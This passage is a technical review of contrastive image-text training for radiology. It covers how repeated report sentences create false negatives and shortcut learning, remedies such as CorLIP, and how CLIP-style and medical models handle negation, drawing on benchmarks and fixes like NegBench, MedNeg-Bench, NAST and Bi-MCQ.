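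$$p_i(j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

and the loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log p_i(i)$$

A second loss has the same form but measures how well the model picks the image that belongs to each text, and training minimizes a weighted average of the two. An untrained model gives every text a probability of about $1/B$, so its loss is about $\log B$, or 4.85 for a batch of 128.

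After training, the model can score a finding without any labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares an image with a sentence such as "There is pneumothorax" and uses their similarity as the score.

The loss assumes that only one text in the batch fits each image, which is roughly true of web captions but not of radiology reports. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) reports that the impression "No acute cardiopulmonary process" appears 37,962 times in MIMIC-CXR, and that even one six-sentence description of a normal chest appears word for word 2,209 times.

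Researchers call an image-text pair a false negative when training treats it as a mismatch even though the text correctly describes the image. The term doesn't refer to negation, so "Small left pleural effusion" also forms a false negative with the image of every other patient who has one. Statements of absence produce far more false negatives because most findings are absent in most patients.

Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, counted false negatives in 1,000 batches from MIMIC-CXR, using CheXbert to decide which sentences fit which images:

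| Sentence | Other images it fits, batch of 128 | Other images it fits, batch of 1,024 | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No lung opacity" | 84.9 | 686.3 | 67% |
| "Lung opacity" | 13.7 | 111.2 | 11% |
| "Fracture" | 2.1 | 17.2 | 1.7% |

*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* had already noted in 2023 that the rate depends on the finding.

For web images, larger batches usually help because they contain a greater variety of wrong captions. In radiology, they also contain more texts that are treated as wrong even though they fit the image. Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 32 by default. When they searched for images with a text query, 57.5% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 50.3% for batches of 128 and 55.8% for batches of 16. Batch size made little difference to classification.

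### Compatible texts and the loss floor

Gao and colleagues call a text compatible with an image if everything the text asserts is true of the patient. The text doesn't have to describe the whole image. Suppose a batch contains the invented patient's image, paired with "No pneumothorax", and three other patients' sentences:

| Sentence | Compatible with the image | Standard target | Shared target | Difference |
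|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax" (the image's own) | yes | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| "No evidence of pneumothorax" | yes | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" | yes | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| "Large right pneumothorax" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard target, $e_i$, gives all the weight to the image's own text. The shared target, $q_i$, divides that weight equally among the $m$ compatible texts (here, $m = 3$).

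Training moves the similarities for image $i$ in the direction $e_i - p_i$. Gao and colleagues split this direction in two by adding and subtracting $q_i$:

$$e_i - p_i = \underbrace{(q_i - p_i)}_{\text{semantic part}} + \underbrace{(e_i - q_i)}_{\text{identity part}}$$

The semantic part trains the model to tell true sentences from false ones, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns to do so. The identity part, shown in the last column of the table, raises the score of the image's own sentence and lowers the scores of the other true ones. It contains no $p_i$, so it stays the same size however much the model has learned.

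A model that divides its probability equally among the compatible texts gives the image's own text $1/m$. Its loss is therefore $\log m$, which Gao and colleagues call the semantic floor. At this point the semantic part is zero, but the identity part still rewards anything that makes the image's own text stand out. If a feature raises only the similarity of the true pair, the loss changes at the rate

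$$-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With $m = 32$, this is −0.97, so the reward for such a feature is nearly as large as possible. It would be zero with the shared target.

Features useful for this matching include a radiologist's favorite phrases and sentence order in the text, and markers, tubes and other identifying details in the image. They don't help with a test sentence like "There is pneumothorax", which contains none of a particular radiologist's phrasing.

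A model that uses only medical information can still have a loss below the floor. It can do this by learning to tell small effusions from large ones when the list of facts doesn't distinguish them. It can also rank "mildly enlarged heart" above "no pleural effusion" when both are true of a patient, because a sentence that fits few patients is more likely to come from this patient's report. So a loss below the floor suggests that a model uses shortcuts but doesn't prove it.

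### What happens in larger batches

The identity part matters most at the start of training, when every $p_i(j)$ is about $1/B$. The two parts are then at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The semantic part's share of this total, which Gao and colleagues call its share of the gradient energy, is

$$\frac{B-m}{m(B-1)}$$

As an illustration, suppose a quarter of the texts in each batch are compatible with the image:

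| Batch size $B$ | Compatible texts $m$ | Loss at chance, $\log B$ | Floor, $\log m$ | Semantic share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 4.85 | 3.47 | 2.4% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 6.93 | 5.55 | 0.3% |

The gap between chance and the floor is 1.39 in both rows, so the model can gain no more from learning the medicine with the larger batch. If each image were compatible only with its own text, as is nearly the case with web captions, $m$ would be 1 and the semantic share would be 100% at any batch size.

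Experiments are needed to tell whether training fails at a share of 0.3%. The calculation covers only the similarities for a single image, but training updates network weights used for every image. In the updates to these weights, the identity parts of different images may partly cancel, while the semantic parts add up.

### Two failures in training

Gao and colleagues trained standard contrastive models on 60,000 pairs of frontal chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. With batches of 128, zero-shot AUROC rose and then fell while the training loss kept improving. It fell from a peak of 66.1 (out of 100) to 60.1 for models trained on whole reports, from 68.1 to 61.1 for those trained on impressions, and from 68.2 to 66.5 for those trained on single sentences. An ordinary classifier with the same image encoder and training images did not decline this way, so general overfitting is a less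 likely explanation.

With batches of 1,024, the models learned almost nothing. AUROC stayed near 50 and the loss near $\log B$. Both failures also occurred with SigLIP, a contrastive loss that judges each image-text pair separately.

Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once. They identified the peaks from test scores, so the peaks show how far a model declined rather than the performance a user could expect. They also used learning rates up to four times as high for larger batches, which may have contributed to the second failure.

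Over 200 passes through their data, Zhang and colleagues found that models with a lower contrastive loss on held-out pairs also did better on classification and retrieval. Memorizing details of the training pairs doesn't help on held-out pairs, so this result doesn't contradict a decline in accuracy while the *training* loss improves.

If the model starts relying on shortcuts after its peak, it should also match phrases to less relevant parts of the image. Gao and colleagues tested this by checking whether the point that best matched a phrase fell inside a box that radiologists had approved. For an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 0.394 at the peak to 0.213 at the end of training. In their example images, the highlighted region moved from the heart to markers and medical devices.

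### CLEVR-Radiology

Real reports have other problems that could cause these failures, including omissions, hedges and labeler errors. To isolate the effect of shared statements, Gao and colleagues built CLEVR-Radiology, a set of 60,000 computer-generated images with matching reports.

Every image shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, which stand in for the anatomy. Each object has a color, a size and a material. Gray, medium and rubber are normal, and anything else is an abnormality. Six of the twelve attributes are abnormal in 20% of images and the other six in 3%. The reports mention every abnormality. They also mention some normal attributes, with sentences such as "No abnormal size of the sphere." Random colored patches in the images give a model something irrelevant to memorize.

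Almost 95% of the reports have unique wording, but they describe only 707 different combinations of normal and abnormal attributes. Comparing the texts word by word would therefore miss most of the overlap.

Both failures appeared again. Accuracy rose and then fell with batches of 256, and it stayed near chance with batches of 4,096. Because the facts behind each image are known exactly, Gao and colleagues could calculate the loss floor before training. Accuracy peaked when the loss was close to that floor. Both failures disappeared when they switched to shared targets.

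This is good evidence that shared statements alone can cause both failures, since these reports contain no hedges and omit no abnormalities. It doesn't show how much of the decline on real X-rays is due to shared statements.

### Earlier ways to soften false negatives

Several groups had already tried treating false negatives as partial or full matches. *Bootstrapping Chest CT Image Understanding by Distilling Knowledge from X-ray Expert Models* (2024) treats identical reports as matches, which works for fixed templates but misses that "No pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" mean the same thing. *FaNe* (2025) looks for reports with similar text instead.

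But reports with similar text can differ in meaning. Ko and Park give the example of "Mild cardiomegaly. The lungs are clear." A text encoder gave it a similarity of 0.768 to a report with clear lungs and a normal heart, but only 0.692 to one with a moderately enlarged heart and no effusion. In their tests on a pneumonia dataset, ordinary contrastive training reached a zero-shot AUROC of 81.2, and SoftCLIP, which relies mainly on text similarity, reached 76.6. Their own method, which combines text similarity with the similarity of CheXbert labels and ignores values below a threshold, reached 84.4.

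Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, had used only the extracted findings. If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between the findings for image $i$ and text $j$, from 0 to 1, their target is

$$y_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ik}}}$$

This removes the all-or-nothing choice, but the weighting is very soft. A text that shares no findings with the image still gets 37% as much weight as a perfect match, because $e^0/e^1 \approx 0.37$.

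The repeated normal reports are useful, so deleting them, another option, has a drawback. Ko and Park added 130,000 normal X-rays to MIMIC-CXR, all with the report "No active lung lesion". Zero-shot AUROC for pneumonia fell from 81.2 to 77.2 with ordinary training and from 84.4 to 82.1 with their soft targets. But the additions helped on a test of matching a normal X-ray to the one normal report mixed in with 2,999 abnormal ones. Two models trained without the additions succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, while accuracy with them exceeded 80%.

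Some remedies treat whatever a report leaves out as normal. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) matches individual organs with their descriptions, which multiplies the number of normal samples. It treats an organ as normal if the impression doesn't mention it, and counts these samples as matches for each other. This removes many false negatives, but any abnormal organ the impression doesn't mention is wrongly matched with normal ones.

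### CorLIP

Gao and colleagues' own correction, CorLIP, replaces the standard target with an estimate of the shared one:

1. A parser reads each full report and lists which findings are present and absent. This list stands in for the true state of the image.
2. Training draws one sentence from each report, and the parser's output gives the findings that the sentence asserts.
3. For every image and sentence in the batch, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if all of the sentence's findings agree with the image's list and 0 if they don't. For longer texts, it is the share that agree, so a report with four of five findings in agreement gets 0.8.
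4. The target for each image is its row of $C$ divided by the row's total.

The loss for image $i$ is then

$$\ell_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}\,\log p_i(j)$$

with a corresponding version for matching texts to images. The encoders and the rest of the training procedure stay the same.

Unlike a similarity score, this rule works in only one direction. The sentence "No pneumothorax" fully matches a patient with a large effusion and no pneumothorax, even though that patient's report is mostly about the effusion.

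Gao and colleagues tried two parsers. CheXbert covers 13 findings and doesn't distinguish left from right, while a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma covers 30 findings and makes that distinction. The table compares training with each parser to standard training and to the two earlier methods, which they retrained on the same data. All models used batches of 128.

| Method | Training text | MIMIC-CXR AUROC, peak | MIMIC-CXR AUROC, end | CheXpert AUROC | VinDr AUROC | Pointing accuracy |
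|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | reports | 66.1 | 60.1 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 22.4 |
| Standard | sentences | 68.2 | 66.5 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 30.7 |
| MedCLIP | sentences | 77.4 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 32.3 |
| Ko and Park | reports | 78.9 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| CorLIP, CheXbert | sentences | 81.6 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 37.7 |
| CorLIP, MedGemma | sentences | 75.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 41.6 |

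The decline after the peak nearly disappears with either parser. The MIMIC-CXR scores favor CheXbert because the test labels cover almost the same findings as CheXbert and also come from reports. CheXpert and VinDr, a chest X-ray dataset annotated by radiologists, are fairer tests. MedGemma did better on both, although it scored below the two earlier methods on MIMIC-CXR.

The correction also made larger batches usable. With MedGemma and single sentences, peak AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rose from 71.1 for batches of 16 to 77.0 for batches of 512, and was still 75.7 for batches of 2,048. The correction also increased the gain from doubling the training set. CorLIP's score with CheXbert rose from 81.6 to 86.5, while the best standard score rose only from 68.2 to 70.6.

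These gains depend mostly on training with sentences. Corrected training on reports or impressions still failed with batches of 1,024. With batches of 128, models trained on impressions still lost 6.5 or 7.4 points after their peak, about as much as without the correction. Gao and colleagues attribute this to reducing several findings to one agreement score, and to how much impressions leave out.

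On abdominal CT scans from Merlin, standard training on reports peaked at an AUROC of 67.9 and then fell by about 5 points. Training on sentences raised the peak to 75.8, and adding the correction raised it to 79.3. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from splitting the reports into sentences. The batches held at most 18 scans, so the experiment did not test large batches.

### What the parser decides

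CorLIP uses a labeler, which contrastive training was supposed to avoid. In the X-ray experiments, uncertain findings count as absent, so the invented patient's "possible atelectasis" makes the image a match for "No atelectasis". Yet Irvin and colleagues had found that treating uncertain findings as absent gave the worst results for atelectasis. The CT parser doesn't count uncertain findings as present.

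Findings the radiologist left out are harder to handle. Gao and colleagues count a finding only if the candidate text mentions it, but they don't specify what happens if the image's own report doesn't mention it. If the parser's blank means "absent", the invented patient's image matches "Heart size is normal", even though that sentence is false for this patient. If a blank never matches anything, "No rib fracture" remains a false negative for every patient with intact ribs whose report doesn't mention them.

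The list of findings also determines what the model is trained to learn. With CheXbert, "left pleural effusion" fully matches a patient with an effusion on the right. A very detailed list would have the opposite problem, because few texts would match and the target would again be close to the standard one. If the parser finds none of the listed findings in a sentence, CorLIP matches that sentence only with its own image.

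### Relabeling or ignoring false negatives

Other recent methods remove doubtful pairs from the loss instead of labeling them as matches. If every compatible text except the image's own is removed from the sum in $p_i$, the only other texts left are false ones, and the floor falls to zero. Wrongly removing a pair also does less harm than wrongly labeling it a match, because the model just learns nothing from a removed pair.

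Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding*, use both approaches. For each finding, they compare the status of two patients:

- If it is absent in both, the pair counts as a match.
- If it is present in one and absent in the other, the pair counts as a mismatch.
- If it is unknown in either, training ignores the pair.
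- If it is present in both, the pair is a mismatch when the descriptions conflict, such as left and right. Otherwise, training ignores it.

This is a more cautious way to handle findings that a report doesn't mention. Turning the scheme off reduced pointing accuracy on one dataset from 65.6% to 58.5%. But it changed AUROC by less than one point on each of three classification datasets, and one of these scores was slightly higher without the scheme.

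In *SCCL-DT*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) ignore pairs whose images or reports are unusually similar, without using a list of findings. They then train a final model to imitate two models that used different versions of this rule. The final model's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.850, compared with 0.836 for the model they built on, though some of the gain may come from combining two models. The rule was only roughly accurate. Among the ignored pairs in which both patients had an abnormality, 3.96% had identical sets of findings, compared with 1.83% of all pairs in which both patients had an abnormality.

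*SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relabeling. It broke reports into short standard sentences and looked for pairs of patients who shared one. Labeling these pairs as matches lowered AUROC on one dataset from 86.3 to 79.0, and pointing accuracy on another from 90.4% to 70.7%. Ignoring the pairs lowered five of seven scores slightly. *SentZero* instead left the contrastive loss unchanged and added a small second loss that pulls the most relevant parts of an image toward the shared sentence. This improved five of the seven scores, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.4 points, and the experiments used a single random seed.

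These results are hard to reconcile with CorLIP's large gains from relabeling. One possible reason is that the two methods weight common sentences differently. CorLIP divides a fixed total weight among all the texts that fit an image. Yoon and colleagues' loss averages over matching pairs, so adding thousands of "no pneumothorax" matches could leave little weight for rare findings. Their standard model also trained well with batches of 256 and all of MIMIC-CXR, so false negatives don't always do as much damage as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

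An image encoder can also learn without mismatched pairs. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning* (2026) trains one to predict the numbers that a fixed text encoder assigns to the image's own report, and reports better zero-shot scores than several standard methods on three chest X-ray datasets. Its loss doesn't use other patients' reports as wrong answers, so "no pleural effusion" can be correct for any number of images.

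## Whether models tell a finding from its negation

The methods in the last section determine which images "No pneumothorax" should match. They can work only if a model distinguishes that sentence from "Pneumothorax", which many image-text models barely do. Researchers call treating "no X" much like "X" affirmation bias. A radiologist who uses a biased model to search an archive for "consolidation with no pleural effusion" may mostly get images that show both findings.

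### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test items on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. It has two main tasks. In the retrieval task, a model searches a collection with a description that mentions something absent, and succeeds if the image that belongs to the description is among its top five results. In the multiple-choice task, it picks the correct description of an image from four options. For a photograph of a motorbike with nobody in it, the options amount to:

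- There is no person. (correct)
- There is a person but no motorbike.
- There is a person.
- There is no motorbike.

CLIP picks the option most similar to the image. If it ignores the word "no", the last option reduces to "motorbike", which fits the image well, and the correct one reduces to "person", which doesn't. A model with affirmation bias will therefore get most of these questions wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right. On questions about photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer only affirmed objects, and 3% of the time when it only denied one.

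Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, did no better on these questions, and neither did two newer models of the same general type. But LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, did much better. This means the image encoder keeps enough information to answer many of the questions, so the problem is more likely in how CLIP represents the text or compares it with the image.

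In the medical part of NegBench, a model first does a control task, choosing between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". (A lung opacity is an area that looks whiter than normal lung.) The model then chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy dropped by 15.8% on the second task for BioMedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, and by 33.2% for CONCH.

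These drops are weak evidence about negation in radiology. CONCH is a model for microscope images of tissue, so chest X-rays are outside its domain. The two tasks also differ in more than negation, because distinguishing an opacity from atelectasis is a different visual problem from detecting an opacity.

### Why CLIP ignores "no"

One explanation is that CLIP's training captions rarely contain negation, since people seldom mention what a photograph lacks when they caption it. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation.

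Another reason is that the contrastive loss doesn't require the model to use the negating word. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that "a dog on the grass" almost never appears in the same batch as "a dog not on the grass", so a model that reduces each caption to a list of objects can still match nearly every image to its caption.

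Alhamoud and colleagues' attempts to fix CLIP are relevant to both explanations. They used a language model to add absent objects to the captions of about 10 million web images, after checking with an object detector that the objects were absent. They then trained CLIP further on different versions of this data and tested it on COCO, another collection of photographs. All scores are percentages.

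| Further training | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, captions with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Captions with negation, plus multiple-choice questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Adding negated captions raised the multiple-choice score by 8.1 points, which supports the first explanation. Adding questions whose wrong options differ mainly in what they negate raised it by another 7.1 points, which supports the second, although these questions also had the same format as the test. Even then, the model got almost half of the questions wrong.

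The second row shows a problem with the retrieval task. Training on the original captions, with no added negation, improved retrieval with negated captions by 6.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training on negated captions, but the multiple-choice score fell. A model can apparently get much better at finding the right photograph for a negated caption without learning anything about negation, because the caption also describes what is in the photograph.

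Sammani and colleagues argue more broadly against retrieval scores. COCO has many similar photographs, so several may fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", but the benchmark counts only one as correct. They instead asked a multimodal language model whether each retrieved image matched the rest of the query and whether it contained the object that should be absent.

By this measure, the top result satisfied the whole query 40.3% of the time for the original CLIP, 43.8% for the version Alhamoud and colleagues trained on negated captions, and 53.1% for NegCLIP, a version trained on captions with altered word order. NegCLIP did better because its top results more often matched the rest of the query. Among the top results that did, the unwanted object was absent in 85% of cases for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for Alhamoud and colleagues' version. Many of those images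 would have lacked the object anyway, so the 85% doesn't show that CLIP used the word "no".

These objections don't explain the 3% score on multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct option, and a model that scores that far below chance must systematically favor wrong ones.

### A negation direction in CLIP

Sammani and colleagues also found that CLIP's text encoder does represent negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using only the encoder's internal state. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on held-out captions for all three versions of CLIP they tested.

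A classifier could achieve this just by detecting words such as "no", so the more informative test is whether the signal can change what CLIP retrieves. The classifier's weights $w$ define a direction in the encoder's internal state $h$. For a negated query, Sammani and colleagues moved the state a little way in that direction at every layer:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

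With $\alpha = 0.13$, this raised the share of correct top results on 900 simple queries from 44.9% to 54.3%, without changing CLIP's weights. Alhamoud and colleagues' version, trained on millions of negated captions, scored 53.1%. That version scored slightly higher with two smaller judge models, so the two approaches are about equal on this measure.

Sammani and colleagues conclude that training on artificial negated captions makes CLIP less robust, because the retrained models did worse on unusual scenes such as "a giraffe but not outdoors". But that test had only ten queries. The original CLIP's top result was correct for six, compared with five for each of the two retrained models and eight for the adjusted CLIP. A difference of one query doesn't support a conclusion about robustness. The result on the 900 queries is better evidence, and it suggests that CLIP has information about negation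 that its similarity scores mostly don't reflect.

### MedNeg-Bench

If a model is less accurate on negated descriptions, it could be ignoring the word "no", or those descriptions could be harder for some other reason. Radiology allows a better comparison because radiologists can describe many absent findings without a negation.

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, used this to build MedNeg-Bench, which has one pair of multiple-choice questions for each of 6,965 chest X-ray studies. Each question covers three findings, and its four options combine their presence and absence in different ways. In one version of the question, the options deny findings with words like "no" or "without". In the other, a language model has replaced each denial with a phrase that two radiologists helped to choose:

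| Absent finding | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | "normal heart size" |
| Pleural effusion | "sharp costophrenic angles" |
| Pneumonia | "aerated alveoli" |
| Pneumothorax | "fully expanded lungs" |

(The costophrenic angles are the lower corners of the lungs on an X-ray, which fluid makes look blunt. Alveoli are the lung's air sacs.)

Abbasi and colleagues tested seven medical image-text models without further training: BioMedCLIP, MedCLIP, PubMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP, UniMed-CLIP, QwenCLIP and BioViL-T. All seven scored lower on the version with negation. The general-purpose CLIP scored 15.4 percentage points lower.

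The gap between the two versions measures affirmation bias fairly directly. In the negated version, all four options name the same three findings, so a model that only matches names to the image can't distinguish the options. In the other version, each option names only the findings it describes as present, so matching names works. A model can therefore score higher on the second version even if it can't interpret "aerated alveoli".

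But the two versions aren't always equivalent. For the patient in the invented report, "no pneumothorax" is true, but "fully expanded lungs" would be false if the possible atelectasis is real. This mismatch would tend to make the version without negation harder, so it's unlikely to have caused the gap.

### Why training on reports doesn't solve the problem

CLIP may fail on negation because its training data rarely includes it, but that can't explain failures in models trained on radiology reports, where negation is common. Some of the seven models, including BioMedCLIP and PMC-CLIP, trained mostly on figures and captions from biomedical papers, but MedCLIP did train on reports.

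In *Bi-MCQ*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested three other models built for chest X-rays and reports. They used each model's score for "There is X" to detect the finding, and its score for "There is no X" to detect its absence. If a model ignored "no" completely, the two scores would be identical, and the AUROC for detecting absence would be 1 minus the AUROC for detecting the finding. The table compares this value with the actual results on ChestX-ray14.

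| Model | "There is X" | "There is no X" | "There is no X", if the model ignored "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |

MedKLIP and KAD score within 0.03 of what they would if they ignored the word "no". Both usually match "There is no pneumothorax" more closely to an image with a pneumothorax than to one without. CARZero responds to "no", but not enough to score above 0.5.

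Kim and Lee attribute this to the training objective. "There is edema" and "There is no edema" both name the same finding, and most patients lack most findings, so matching images with statements of absence is easy and teaches the model little. The previous section suggests a related reason. Such statements hardly help to distinguish one patient's report from another's, so the model learns what "effusion" looks like mainly from patients who have one.

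Unfamiliar wording may also explain part of the failure. MedKLIP, for instance, reduces reports to medical terms and the relations between them before training, so its training data may have included few complete sentences like "There is no edema".

### How comparing "X" with "no X" can still work

CheXzero, a chest X-ray model from 2022, relies on negation and detects findings well enough that its paper has "Expert-level detection" in the title. It compares each image with a positive and a negative prompt, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". If the similarities are $s_+$ and $s_-$, the probability of the finding is

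$$p = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)}}$$

Only the difference between the similarities matters. Suppose an image with a pneumothorax scores 4.0 for the positive prompt and 3.5 for the negative one, while an image without a pneumothorax scores 2.0 and 2.2. The negative prompt alone ranks the images wrongly, because it gives the image with a pneumothorax the higher score. But the differences are +0.5 and −0.2, which rank them correctly.

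This method therefore doesn't require the model to encode the meaning of "no pneumothorax". The two prompts can have nearly identical representations, as long as the small difference between them points in a useful direction. Subtracting one similarity from the other also removes whatever raises both, such as the image's general resemblance to chest X-ray text.

Kim and Lee found that pairing a positive prompt with a negative one only sometimes works. On ChestX-ray14, CARZero's AUROC was 0.773 with paired prompts, compared with 0.429 for the negative prompt alone and 0.811 for the positive prompt alone. For KAD, adding the negative prompt lowered AUROC from 0.788 to 0.602. CheXzero's success is therefore evidence that its two prompts differ in a useful way, but it doesn't show that the model would rank images correctly for a query such as "no pneumothorax".

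### NAST

Abbasi and colleagues' remedy, also called NAST, tries to retrain mainly the parts of the text encoder that process negation. They first located these parts with a method called causal tracing:

1. They took an image and two captions, one correct ("There is no edema") and one false ("There is severe edema").
2. They ran both captions through the text encoder and recorded its internal states for the false one.
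3. They ran the correct caption again, but replaced the state at one layer and word position with the recorded one.
4. They measured how much of the difference between the two captions' similarity scores this removed:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{replaced}}}{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{false}}}$$

If the correct caption scores 0.30, the false one 0.20 and the altered run 0.24, the effect is 0.6, because the altered run's score is 0.06 below the correct caption's, out of a gap of 0.10 between the two captions. Over about 5,000 caption pairs, the effect was largest in the first four layers, then dropped and partly recovered toward the last layers.

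They then trained small added weights in the text encoder on almost a million statements about MIMIC-CXR images. Each false statement changed one detail of a true one, which could be the finding's presence, location or severity. They rescaled the layers' effects to run from 0 to 1, which gave each layer a weight $\alpha_\ell$, and multiplied that layer's gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha_\ell}$ so that the layers most involved in negation would change most.

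The table compares NAST with other versions of CLIP on picking the correct statement from a set of similar ones, and on MedNeg-Bench. ConCLIP is a version trained on negated captions that follow a fixed template.

| Model | Correct statement chosen (%) | Gap on MedNeg-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| CLIP with paired prompts | 33.7 | 11.3 |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9 | 9.8 |
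| NegCLIP | 41.3 | 8.5 |
| ConCLIP | 44.9 | 7.6 |
| Alhamoud and colleagues' CLIP | 48.7 | 6.3 |
| NAST | 55.6 | 2.8 |

Abbasi and colleagues report that NAST's gap on MedNeg-Bench shrank because its score on negated questions rose. The rise matters because a model that guessed on both versions of the benchmark would have no gap either.

Most of NAST's advantage doesn't come from weighting the layers. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the method from Alhamoud and colleagues on the same medical statements, it chose correctly 52.1% of the time, compared with 54.3% for NAST. Making NAST's layer weights much more even lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

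It's also unclear how the weighting works. NAST uses AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying all of a layer's gradients by the same constant should have little effect. Yet Abbasi and colleagues report that the three most important layers received 52.6% of the total change in weights, compared with 28.4% in ordinary fine-tuning.

On 500 CheXpert studies with radiologists' labels, NAST improved accuracy from CLIP's 58.3% to 63.7%, which is still poor for detecting findings. Applying NAST to BioMedCLIP raised the share of correctly chosen statements from 46.5% to 52.7%.

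### Bi-MCQ

Kim and Lee replaced the contrastive loss with multiple-choice questions. Given an image, the model picks the true statement from options that affirm findings, deny them or do both. Given a statement, it picks an image that fits. The model therefore has to choose between "There is edema" and "There is no edema" for the same image. They trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on it and three other datasets. The table shows AUROC for CARZero before and after this training.

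| Dataset | "There is no X", before | "There is no X", after | Paired prompts, before | Paired prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.429 | 0.836 | 0.773 | 0.849 |
| OpenI | 0.393 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.859 |
| CheXpert | 0.491 | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| PadChest | 0.393 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.825 |

The negative prompt went from worse than guessing to about as good as the positive one on every dataset. But detection with paired prompts improved by less than 0.02 on OpenI and PadChest and got slightly worse on CheXpert. Correcting affirmation bias matters for searches and for checking statements, but it adds little to detection when the paired prompts already work.

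The results were less consistent for the other two models. On PadChest, the training lowered MedKLIP's paired-prompt AUROC from 0.533 to 0.489 and left KAD's at about 0.45.

Kim and Lee also froze CARZero's image and text encoders and trained only the layers that combine image and text. On ChestX-ray14, the negative prompt still scored 0.781, compared with 0.836 after full training. The frozen text encoder must therefore have already represented negation in some form, much as Sammani and colleagues found for CLIP.

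The training labels limit what the model can learn about absence. The ChestX-ray14 labels come from reports, so if a report omits a visibly enlarged heart, the model learns that "There is no cardiomegaly" is true for that image.

### Added modules

CLIPGlasses, from Xiao and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and adds two small networks. For "a kitchen with no fridge", the first network extracts a representation of "fridge" from the text. The second predicts how strongly the fridge should count against an image. The final score is

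$$S = S_{\text{text}} - \lambda\,S_{\text{negated}}$$

where $S_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's usual similarity, $S_{\text{negated}}$ is the image's similarity to the negated object (or zero if that is negative), and $\lambda$ is the predicted strength. A classifier turns the correction off for texts without a negation.

This design largely preserves CLIP's other abilities. Adding the networks lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 53.9% to 53.3%, while ConCLIP's accuracy was 51.0%. The average $\lambda$ was also larger for "no" than for "may not be", so CLIPGlasses may be able to treat hedges differently from firm denials.

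On a test similar to its training data, CLIPGlasses was right 96.6% of the time. On NegBench's COCO questions, which have more varied wording, it scored only 34.5%, or 35.9% with a different training set. Guessing would give 25%, so CLIPGlasses has not solved the problem. It is also unclear how much, if at all, it improves on unmodified CLIP, because Alhamoud and colleagues give two scores for that model on these questions, 39% in the main results and 16% in an appendix.

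### Negation inside language models

LLaVA's better results suggest that language models handle negation better than CLIP's text encoder does. They still make many mistakes, and researchers have traced some to particular parts of the models.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 unfinished sentences like "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect next word. The correct word got the higher probability in 92–97% of sentences without a negation but only 45–58% of those with one, where guessing would give 50%.

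Yet inserting the negation shifted the odds toward the right answer in 95–98% of cases. For instance, adding "cannot" might lower the odds in favor of "bird" from 20:1 to 2:1, which would still leave "bird" as the model's top answer.

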